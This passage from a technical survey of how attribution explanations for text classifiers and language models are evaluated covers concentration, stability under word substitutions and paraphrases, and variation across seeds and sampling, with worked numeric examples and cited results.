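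Some papers build such a transformation into the measure itself. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) studies scores over a language model's vocabulary, not over input tokens, and turns them into shares with a softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The result depends on the size of the raw scores and on the temperature $\tau$, which the paper sets to 1 by default. For the magnitudes in G, a temperature of 1 gives 7.8 effective tokens, close to a uniform spread over all eight, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 1.2. Entropy calculated this way is not comparable with Bhatt's.

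### Concentrated scores on the wrong tokens

Shuffling the scores among the tokens changes neither entropy nor the Gini index. If the 0.60 in G moved from "superb" to "The", both measures would stay the same. Concentration therefore has no useful chance level, unlike measures of agreement, and does not show whether the right tokens scored highest. A method that always gave the entire score to the first token would have an entropy of 0 and the highest possible Gini index on every input.

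Many large language models direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Scores taken directly from these attention weights would look concentrated for that reason alone. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) shows the pattern in two randomly chosen attention heads of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

They then measured how much each token adds to the output of an attention layer by multiplying its attention weight by the size of the vector it passes on and by how well that vector's direction matches the layer's output. On this measure, the first token contributed very little in the same two heads. They argue that sink tokens still have a function, damping the influence of other tokens, but high attention to the first token does not mean that the model drew content from it.

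It is also a mistake to penalize a correct explanation for being diffuse. A classifier's prediction for a long review may depend on the balance of dozens of mildly positive and negative words, and a faithful attribution would then have to spread its scores over all of them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. Some researchers still use concentration to choose between methods. For instance, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) includes the Gini index among the metrics it uses to score six attribution methods.

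### Results on trained models

The way a model is trained can affect how concentrated its attribution scores are. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied models trained on inputs that had been altered slightly to make the model's error as large as possible. They showed that in single-layer networks, this training tends to push the weights of features that are only weakly related to the label towards zero. A feature's integrated gradients score in such a network is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the scores become sparse as well.

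They found the same effect in deeper networks for images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. A standard penalty on large weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. On two tabular datasets, with single-layer models, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. The gains on one of them, Spambase, were 0.15 and 0.17.

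Chalasani and colleagues report gains in the Gini index instead of its levels because some of their inputs were already sparse. Images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are mostly black, so even ordinary training gave a high Gini index there, which is again the effect of added zeros. The gains also reflect a change in the model, which came to rely on fewer features, so they aren't evidence that one attribution method is better than another.

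*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared the image model CLIP with versions trained to resist adversarial changes. Merging pixels into coarser blocks changed the Gini index of the attribution maps more for the resistant versions than for the standard model, so the size of any difference between the models depends on the resolution. For text, the equivalent choice of resolution is between word pieces, words and sentences.

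For text, Sun and colleagues measured entropy on two older models, BERT and BART, using the SNLI dataset for natural language inference and the FEVER dataset for checking claims against evidence. They calculated entropy over only the highest-scoring tokens, and the number of tokens varied from input to input. For comparison, they also calculated it for random numbers between 0 and 1 and for equal scores, which give the maximum entropy.

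| Model and dataset | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random scores | Equal scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.91 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| BERT, FEVER | 2.76 | 2.22 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| BART, SNLI | 1.86 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 2.76 |
| BART, FEVER | 2.82 | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

Attention was clearly the most concentrated method on BERT, but Shapley values were the most concentrated on BART. Integrated gradients on BART and FEVER were less concentrated than random numbers, though this comparison depends partly on how the random numbers are chosen. Numbers from a distribution with a few large values and many small ones would have had a lower entropy, and more of the real methods might have failed to beat them.

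The attention scores came from a single head in the last layer, the one that Sun and colleagues judged most important. Averaging over several heads would probably have given a higher entropy, for the reason Bhatt and colleagues' example shows.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods on text classifiers, includes both entropy and the Gini index. In a test on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, integrated gradients did best on concentration. DeepLIFT, another gradient method, did best overall on faithfulness, and SHAP best matched human highlights. Choosing the most concentrated method would therefore have missed the one that looked most faithful.

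Entropy and the Gini index can also favour different methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared six methods on photographs. One of them, IDGI, has a high Gini index because it puts much of its total attribution on a few isolated pixels, but the area around those pixels is noisy. The paper's own method has no such peaks and a less noisy background, and it had the lowest entropy.

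The paper calculated the two measures on differently processed versions of the maps, which may account for some of the disagreement. Its method also uses entropy to compute the scores, so low entropy in the final scores is partly a result of the method's design.

### Whether concentrated scores help readers

Several papers assume that concentrated scores help readers. Chalasani and colleagues call sparse attributions human-friendly, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) makes a similar claim about sparse image maps. Dhaini and colleagues infer from the entropy and Gini results that integrated gradients give simpler explanations. They asked 20 participants how usable and satisfying the toolkit was, but did not test whether people understood concentrated scores better.

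The most relevant evidence from people comes from a different kind of explanation. Subhash and colleagues cite Lage and colleagues (2019) and Narayanan and colleagues (2018) for the finding that the mental effort an explanation demands strongly affects how useful it is. Narayanan and colleagues measured the complexity of sets of if-then rules by counting lines, terms and new concepts. Readers have to work through every line of a rule set but can skip faintly shaded words in a heatmap. A drop in entropy from 1.73 to 1.33 therefore may not save them any effort, and Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy may not match how people think about complexity.

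Tests that replace the human reader with a model do not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's outputs with the help of marked tokens. On BERT, the concentrated attention scores helped the second model less than the more diffuse Shapley values did. But the second model received only the top tokens and their ranks, which do not show how concentrated the scores were. An interface that shows people only the three highest-ranked words leaves out the same information.

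A better experiment would show two groups the same predictions and the same ranking of words, but give one group the original scores and the other the squared scores. Any difference in how well or how quickly the groups predicted the model's behaviour would then come from concentration alone.

The answer may also depend on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list of things to change, with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The scientist has time for a long explanation and can use expert knowledge to discard irrelevant features, but may never discover a real influence that a short explanation left out.

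## Measuring stability under small changes to the input

Unlike concentration, which describes a single set of scores, stability compares the scores for the original input with those for one or more slightly altered copies, which researchers call neighbours. If someone changes "superb" to "excellent" and the classifier still predicts *positive*, most readers would expect almost the same explanation.

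### Choosing neighbours and matching their tokens

To measure stability, an analyst generates slightly changed versions of the input and discards those that change the model's prediction. The analyst then matches the tokens in each remaining version to those in the original, computes the distance between the two sets of attribution scores, and reports either the average or the largest distance.

| Change | Example | Difficulty |
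|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise | Add small random numbers to each token's embedding | No real text has these embeddings |
| Typo | "suprb" for "superb" | The tokenizer may split the word differently |
| Synonym | "excellent" for "superb" | Synonyms can differ in strength or meaning |
| Paraphrase | "Superb acting, but the plot dragged" | Words move, merge or disappear |

The filter on predictions is necessary because explanations of *positive* and *negative* predictions ought to differ. Even tiny changes to the input can change the prediction. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, and the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong. With noise up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong.

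Matching tokens is easy when one word replaces another, but it takes more care with paraphrases, where words can move. Suppose the review were paraphrased as "The plot dragged but the acting was superb" and every word kept its score from G. The two sets of scores have a cosine similarity of 1 if we match them by word, but −0.30 if we match them by position, because "superb" then lines up with "dragged".

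*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that is open to a similar objection. It averages the cosine between the SHAP values of different texts that share a label. The paper applies the measure separately to original and paraphrased reviews, so it never compares a review with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews can have different words in different places, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations are unstable.

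The average distance indicates how much change in the explanation users will typically see, while the largest indicates how much someone could cause on purpose. The largest distance can only grow as the analyst tries more neighbours, so it means little unless the analyst reports how many they tried.

### The worked sentence with one word replaced

Here are invented gradient scores for the review after "excellent" replaces "superb". The ranks are by magnitude.

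| Token | G | New score | Absolute change | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 8 | 7 |
| acting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| was | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 7 | 6 |
| superb → excellent | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| but | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6 | 8 |
| plot | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |
| dragged | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 2 | 3 |

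The changes add up to an L1 distance of 0.34, out of a possible 2, since the magnitudes in each column sum to 1. The Spearman correlation is 0.905 and the top-3 overlap is 1, so the explanation looks stable by both measures. But only one of the top three words keeps its rank. "Dragged" falls from second to third, although its score is unchanged, because "acting" has moved past it.

*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) instead averages the change per word, partly because top-k comparisons can miss changes in rank and magnitude. The average here is 0.34/8, or 0.0425. But the average shrinks in long texts. If the review had 92 more words whose scores did not change, it would be 0.0034.

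Whether a study finds explanations stable can therefore depend on the measure it uses to compare them. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) compares similarity measures for LIME-style explanations of text by how sensitive they are to differences.

### Dividing by the size of the change

A large shift in the scores is more worrying after a small edit than after a large one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore divide the change in the scores by the change in the input. With $a(x)$ for the scores on input $x$, and $x'$ for a neighbour, the local Lipschitz ratio is

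$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a property of functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. A lower ratio means more stable scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Euclidean distance for both parts of the ratio, which suits images and embeddings. For discrete data, they search the test set for pairs of similar examples. Few collections of reviews contain two that differ by one word, so text researchers usually generate neighbours instead.

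Analysts also have to decide how to measure the distance between two texts. If they use the share of words changed, the worked example has a distance of 1/8 and a ratio of 0.34/0.125 = 2.72. In a hundred-word review, a one-word edit that shifted the scores by the same amount would give a ratio of 34. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value is ideal for all purposes, and they use the ratio only to compare methods. Such comparisons need the same distance measure and texts of similar length.

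The ratio can also grow without limit. Many networks contain units that output $\max(0, x)$, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes zero. Two inputs on either side of zero and 0.001 apart give a ratio of 1,000 for the vanilla gradient, and inputs 0.0001 apart give 10,000, although the unit's output hardly differs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the denominator and fixing a radius $r$ for the neighbourhood instead. Their maximum sensitivity is

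$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert$$

The measure is 1 in the jumping gradient example, however close the two inputs are. It is finite whenever the scores are, and an analyst can estimate it by randomly sampling nearby inputs.

The two measures can take their values from different neighbours. Suppose "excellent" lies at an embedding distance of 0.5 from "superb" and shifts the scores by 0.34, while "great" lies at 0.8 and shifts them by 0.40. Maximum sensitivity is 0.40 and comes from "great". The Lipschitz ratio is 0.68 and comes from "excellent", because the shift for "great" is divided by a larger distance, which gives only 0.50.

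Both measures ignore what happened inside the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a small network and a set of neighbours that all receive the same prediction. Some of the neighbours have internal representations far from the original's and close to those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the explanation should change in such cases, and they propose three ratios that share a numerator. Relative input stability is

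$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert,\ \varepsilon\right)}$$

Both divisions inside the norms are element by element, and $\varepsilon$ is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Relative output stability has the same numerator but divides by the change in the logits $h$:

$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\ \varepsilon\right)}$$

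Relative representation stability uses the proportional change in an internal layer. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower is better.

| Measure | Change in scores divided by | What the denominator corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | Distance between the inputs | Some neighbours are further away than others |
| Maximum sensitivity | Nothing | Nothing, but the radius limits how far away neighbours can be |
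| Relative input stability | Proportional change in the input | Distance, and the scale of the input values |
| Relative representation stability | Proportional change in an internal layer | The model processed the neighbour differently |
| Relative output stability | Change in the logits | The model's output moved |

The shared numerator uses proportional changes so that methods with large and small raw scores can be compared, but this exaggerates changes in words with scores near zero. In the worked example, "The" and "acting" both double, so each counts as a change of 100%, while the drop of 0.15 for the most important word counts as only 25%. If "The" had started at 0.001 instead of 0.01, its change would count as 1,900% and far outweigh the others. Because text contains many words with scores near zero, an analyst may prefer to divide the total change by the total magnitude of the scores.

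The proportional changes in the example have an L1 norm of 4.52. Relative output stability for this neighbour would be about 9 if the logit changed by 0.5, and about 90 if it changed by only 0.05. A high value therefore means that the scores changed even though the output barely did.

Agarwal and colleagues compared six methods and random scores on three tabular datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation and output versions of the measure.

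The floor can also determine the result. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applied the measures to a text classifier for Alzheimer's disease, scoring the 512 units of an internal layer instead of words. For one method, gradient × activation, the relative output stability for healthy controls was 16.9347, with almost no variation between people. This equals $\ln(\sqrt{512}/10^{-6})$, the value the formula gives on a logarithmic scale if every score changes by 100% and the output changes by less than a floor of one millionth. The nearly constant value may therefore reflect the measure's settings more than the explanations.

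### Worst-case word substitutions

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the scores can change when word substitutions are chosen to change them. They replaced up to 40% of the words in a text with synonyms from a list, matching the part of speech. Among the versions with the same predicted class as the original, they looked for the one whose scores correlated least with the original's. For comparison, they also substituted synonyms at random.

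The experiments covered five datasets of news articles and film and business reviews, and six models ranging from a simple convolutional network to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attribution methods were vanilla gradients, integrated gradients and, for models that have it, attention. On every dataset, model and method, chosen substitutions lowered the correlation much more than random ones did. With the two gradient methods, no model was clearly more stable than the others. Attention was more stable in transformers than in the LSTM, and within BERT it was less stable in later layers than earlier ones.

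For one news item about Romania offering the US military a base, the Pearson correlation between the integrated gradients scores fell to −0.07, although the model's confidence in the category *World* moved only from 0.99 to 0.97. For a film review, the correlation fell to 0.18 after "arousal" replaced "excitement" and "wattage" replaced "power".

The edits are larger than they seem. The altered news item replaces "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which names a different person. Across the news articles, the most common replacement for "reuters" was "goldman", and for "oil" it was "tar". In film reviews, "movie" most often became "cinematographic". The change in confidence is also larger than it looks. When the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.97, the odds fell by two thirds, from 99:1 to about 32:1.

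Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, dealt with part of this problem by dividing by the size of the edit. Their measure is a Lipschitz ratio for text:

$$k(s) = \max_{s'} \frac{\left(1 - r(s, s')\right)/2}{d_s(s, s')}$$

Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the scores for text $s$ and neighbour $s'$. The text distance $d_s$ is either one minus the similarity of the two sentence embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or the relative increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. As before, the predicted class must stay the same.

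The short review "press the delete key" shows the effect of the denominator. Changing "press" to "hit" lowered the correlation to −0.05 with a text similarity of 0.98, and $k$ was 30. Changing it to "newspaper" gave a correlation of 0.6 with a similarity of 0.8, and $k$ was only 1.1. The numerators differ by a factor of less than three, so most of the gap in $k$ comes from the text distance. The higher $k$ for "hit" is appropriate because that change preserves the meaning of the review, while "newspaper" makes it nonsense. But the ratio depends on the quality of the sentence embeddings, which may place two names or two opposites close together.

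The follow-up drew its substitutes from a language model that takes the context into account. With sentence similarity as the denominator, this raised the estimated instability by 30% to 50% for most combinations of model and method. The classifiers, attribution methods and datasets were the same as before, and only the search had improved. An estimate of worst-case instability is therefore a lower bound, and a method may look stable only because the search was weak.

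### Stability compared with tests of faithfulness

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, used a stricter filter. A neighbour could differ from the original input by at most a set number of synonym substitutions, and the model's score for the predicted class had to stay within a set tolerance. They then searched for the neighbour whose token ranking differed most from the original's and reported the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

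They also proposed a measure called sensitivity, which is unrelated to the maximum sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues. It is the size of the smallest change to the top-ranked tokens' embeddings that flips the prediction. If the attribution method has found the tokens that the model relies on, a small change should be enough, so a lower score is better. Unlike a deletion test, it removes no tokens from the sentence.

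The table gives their results on news articles, averaged over three training runs. BiLSTM is an LSTM that processes the text in both directions. Higher scores are better for comprehensiveness, the deletion test from *ERASER*.

| Method | Stability, BERT | Stability, BiLSTM | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Sensitivity, BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.843 | 0.812 | 0.251 | 1.041 |
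| Integrated gradients | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.284 | 1.251 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.609 | 0.753 | 0.233 | 1.330 |
| Gradient × input | 0.390 | 0.773 | 0.081 | 1.379 |
| LIME | 0.115 | 0.292 | 0.461 | 1.178 |
| Random scores | −0.392 | −0.378 | 0.039 | 1.790 |

LIME was the least stable of the real methods on both models, yet on BERT it had by far the highest comprehensiveness and the second-best sensitivity. Choosing a method by stability alone would have ruled it out first. Some of LIME's instability comes from its random masking rather than the synonyms, since its scores vary slightly even when the text is unchanged.

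Stability depends on the model as much as the method. Gradient × input had a stability of 0.390 on BERT and 0.773 on the BiLSTM, with the same data and the same kind of search. A method's stability on one model may therefore not be the same on another.

Random scores came out well below zero because the search keeps the worst neighbour it finds, so the chance level for a worst-case correlation is negative. For BERT on a third dataset, Yelp reviews, random scores got −0.254 and LIME got 0.002, which is above chance.

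Yin and colleagues also introduced their own method, which takes several small steps through the embeddings in the direction that lowers the model's confidence. It was the most stable method on every dataset and also did best on sensitivity, partly because the sensitivity measure uses nearly the same calculation as the method.

### Results on large language models since 2025

Generative models complicate the rule that neighbours must have the same prediction, because a small change to the prompt often changes the response. Shilpika and colleagues replaced prompt tokens one at a time in eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Responses varied more when the replaced token had a larger absolute score. In one prompt, changing the label "Passage" to "Sentence" turned a confused answer from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into a coherent one.

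Edits to important tokens usually change the response, so an analyst who keeps only the altered prompts that produce an identical response will discard most of those edits and overestimate stability. The analyst can instead hold the original response fixed and explain its probability under the altered prompt. Every explanation then has the same target, but the model might never have produced that response to the altered prompt.

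*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested RISE, a method designed to avoid spreading credit over redundant parts of a prompt. Under paraphrasing, the Spearman correlation was 0.69 on average and the top-5 overlap was 0.86. As in the worked sentence, the set of top tokens was more stable than the full ranking. RISE had lower rank stability than other methods in the study but was less affected by redundancy. The paper presents this as a deliberate trade-off, which is reasonable because a method can keep a steady ranking by crediting every copy of a repeated instruction each time.

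The drop can also depend on the size of the units. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) traces unsafe replies back to the conversation turns and text spans that led to them. It compares the attributions with labelled evidence using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. When every user turn was paraphrased, F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for turns but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for spans. The comparison with labels shows that the attributions became less accurate, whereas comparing them only with each other, before and after paraphrasing, would show just how much they changed.

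### Whether the model or the method changed

Unstable scores alone do not show that an attribution method is bad, because the model's output may vary just as much. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores imply for a perturbation and the change that actually occurs. They prove that if the scores vary much more than the model's output around an input, infidelity must be large at some point nearby, though not necessarily at the input that the analyst cares about.

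The model's reasoning may have changed too, even if its predicted class did not. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that keeping the same predicted class is a weak constraint, because a classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few possible answers. The model might classify the original review as positive because of "superb" and the altered one as positive because of "acting". A faithful method should then give the two reviews different attribution scores, which would lower its stability score. Experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola fit this explanation. LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, but their scores for a neural network on the same data varied considerably between nearby points.

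To measure the method separately from the model, Kiourti and colleagues require neighbours to have similar inputs and nearly the same logit for the predicted class. This would exclude cases like one in the second study by Ivankay and colleagues, where the class stayed the same but the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95. In their image experiments, though, Kiourti and colleagues set a loose limit on the logit. Even a tight limit would not fully separate the method from the model, because a model can reach the same logit in different ways. Yin and colleagues limited the change in score but still say that low stability could come from either the model or the method.

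High stability is no more conclusive. Yeh and colleagues note that the best possible explanation by maximum sensitivity is one that gives every input the same scores. Averaging can also buy stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME:

$$L = \frac{\lVert \nabla f \rVert_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

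The numerator is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise halves the bound, but the scores then describe a wider region around the input and may fit the input itself less well.

Moderate averaging can still improve both stability and fidelity. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the maximum sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the trade-off is between describing the model at one input and describing it over a neighbourhood, rather than strictly between stability and fidelity.

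To find out whether the model's behavior changed, the analyst can delete words from both texts and measure the effect. In the worked example, the score for "acting" doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. Suppose that deleting "acting" from the original review lowers the probability of *positive* by 0.04. If deleting it from the version with "excellent" lowers the probability by 0.08, the model depends more on the word in that version, and the higher score may be correct. If the drop is still 0.04, the attribution method is the more likely cause of the change in score. Testing all eight words takes 18 runs of the model, because each version needs eight runs with a word deleted and one with the full text. The analyst then compares the two sets of deletion effects in the same way as the two sets of scores.

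| | Deletion effects similar | Deletion effects changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores similar** | No sign of a problem | The method may have missed a change in the model |
| **Scores changed** | The method is suspect | The scores may be following the model |

Constant scores pass every stability test, but they fail this check whenever the deletion effects change. Like other deletion tests, the check can create unnatural text and miss redundancy between tokens. It is also circular for leave-one-out, which computes its scores by deleting tokens, so the analyst should test that method by substituting plausible alternative words. A vanilla gradient describes the model's response to tiny changes, so it can legitimately change even when the effect of deleting a whole token stays the same. Shifting each embedding by a small fixed amount is a fairer test for it.

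Testing several methods on the same pairs of texts also helps, because the model is a less likely cause if only one method's scores change than if they all do. The published worst-case figures do not allow this comparison directly, because each method is usually tested on its own worst neighbour. But Ivankay and colleagues also applied substitutions chosen for one model and method to others. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some of these substitutions lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random synonyms did. Edits that affect several methods and models probably changed something that matters in the text, which is a reason to have people check whether the substitutes mean the same as the original words.

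How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise for different images. Someone debugging the classifier needs scores that include the noise, even if that makes them unstable. Someone using the classifier to learn about the objects in the images would want scores that leave the noise out, and could reasonably ask for explanations that are more stable than the model.

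## Measuring stability across training seeds and repeated runs

Attribution scores can change even when the text stays the same. LIME and most practical versions of SHAP draw random samples, so a second run on the same model gives somewhat different scores. Training also involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data may rely on different words. Generative models can give different responses to the same prompt, which changes the output that the attribution method has to explain.

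| Source of variation | Keep fixed | Vary | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling in LIME or SHAP | Model, text, explained class | Seed of the attribution method | Scores from repeated runs |
| Training | Data, training settings, text, predicted class | Training seed | Scores from equally accurate models |
| Decoding | Model, prompt | Temperature and similar settings | Scores of the prompt tokens |

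Analysts should measure sampling noise first, because it also adds to the differences between retrained models.

### Sampling noise in LIME and SHAP

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), Yang, Yin and colleagues measured sampling noise in KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for random subsets of tokens. They ran KernelSHAP with five seeds on a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews and compared every pair of runs.

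| Samples per text | Spearman correlation | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |

With 200 samples, a common choice in the literature, two runs agreed on about one of the top five tokens. Agreement was lower for longer texts. The mean squared difference between runs was a poor measure of ranking stability, since it rounded to 0.00 with 25 samples, where the rankings were least stable.

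Yang and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly from the text. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds and gives the same scores every time, even if they are wrong.

LIME has the same problem. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 LIME runs, each with 1,000 samples, on one prediction of a random forest, a non-text model. Only three features were in the top five in every run. *BayLIME* (2020) summarises agreement across runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For random rankings, W averages about $1/m$ over $m$ runs, which is 0.1 for ten runs and 0.5 for two.

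The number of samples needed also depends on the model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated each explanation ten times for 20 news classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, and for many more models of tabular data. Some models needed up to twelve times as many samples as others before the scores stabilized. Captum, a popular software library, defaulted to 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, too few for many of the models. For each new model, an analyst should therefore increase the number of samples until repeated runs agree.

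Whether sampling or retraining matters more depends on the setting. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compared them on medical data with 30 features. When KernelSHAP was run 20 times on one network, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. Some of that gap may come from the data, since the retrained models generally also used different train-test splits. Sampling noise could easily be the larger problem for a long review, which has far more than 30 tokens.

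### Training 200 models to compare their explanations

*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) avoided sampling noise by using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a deterministic method that passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the input words. The model was CamemBERT, a French model based on BERT's architecture, and the task was to distinguish news from opinion in 10,000 French press articles.

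The researchers trained 200 models with different seeds. The seed determined the initial weights of the new layers, the order of the training texts and which neurons dropout disabled. The researchers kept the 100 most accurate models and explained only the texts that all 100 assigned to the same class. The best and worst of these models did not differ significantly in accuracy.

"Equally accurate" here means that the test set was too small to tell the models apart. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same task, the 100 best models scored between 95.4% and 96.6% on 1,000 articles. The paper's formula for the test statistic gives 1.94 for this gap, just below its cutoff of 1.96. With 10,000 articles, the same gap would give 6.1, and Bogaert and colleagues would have had to train more models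 to find 100 that passed.

In the earlier study, models from three seeds all correctly classified a news item about a parliamentary motion, but their explanations differed visibly. Two explanations emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third emphasised political nouns such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne".

### Signal, noise and correlation with the mean

To measure this variation, put the scores in a table with one row per seed and one column per word. Let $a_{s,w}$ be the score that seed $s$ gives word $w$, and $\bar a_w$ that word's mean over the seeds. Then

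$$S = \mathrm{Var}_w(\bar a_w) \qquad N = \mathrm{Mean}_w\big(\mathrm{Var}_s(a_{s,w})\big) \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S}{N}$$

The signal $S$ is how much the mean scores differ between words. The noise $N$ is how much a word's score varies between seeds, averaged over the words. A high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) looks like stability, but the ratio misses changes in the order of the words. Here are two pairs of seeds for a four-word text, both with mean scores (2, 4, 6, 8):

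| First seed | Second seed | SNR | Correlations with the mean |
|---|---|---:|---|
| (5, 7, 9, 11) | (−1, 1, 3, 5) | 0.56 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| (5, 1, 9, 5) | (−1, 7, 3, 11) | 0.56 | 0.32 and 0.80 |

Every score is 3 above or below its word's mean, so the noise is 9 in both rows. The signal is 5, so the SNR is 5/9. But the seeds in the top row rank the words identically, while those in the bottom row rank different words first. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore prefer the Pearson correlation between each seed's scores and the mean explanation. However, adding a constant to all of a seed's scores doesn't change this correlation, so two seeds that both gave exactly (2, 4, 6, 8) would get the same 1.00 as the top row.

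The correlations in the table are also too high, because the mean includes the seed being compared with it. The two seeds in the bottom row have a correlation of −0.32 with each other. With $m$ seeds whose explanations are unrelated, each seed's correlation with the mean is still about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two seeds and 0.10 for a hundred. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert avoid this problem by computing the mean from 90% of the models and correlating each of the other 10% with it. They do this ten times, so that every model gets one correlation.

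To average the correlations, they first apply the Fisher transformation, which makes them closer to normally distributed:

$$F = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With $\bar F$ for the mean of the transformed values and $\hat\sigma$ for their standard deviation, the 96% confidence interval for the average correlation is

$$\left[\tanh\!\left(\bar F - \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right),\ \tanh\!\left(\bar F + \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\right]$$

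Suppose 100 models have $\bar F = 0.80$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.40$. The average correlation is 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.71. The interval is narrow because there are many models. Their individual correlations vary widely and would mostly fall between 0 and 0.92.

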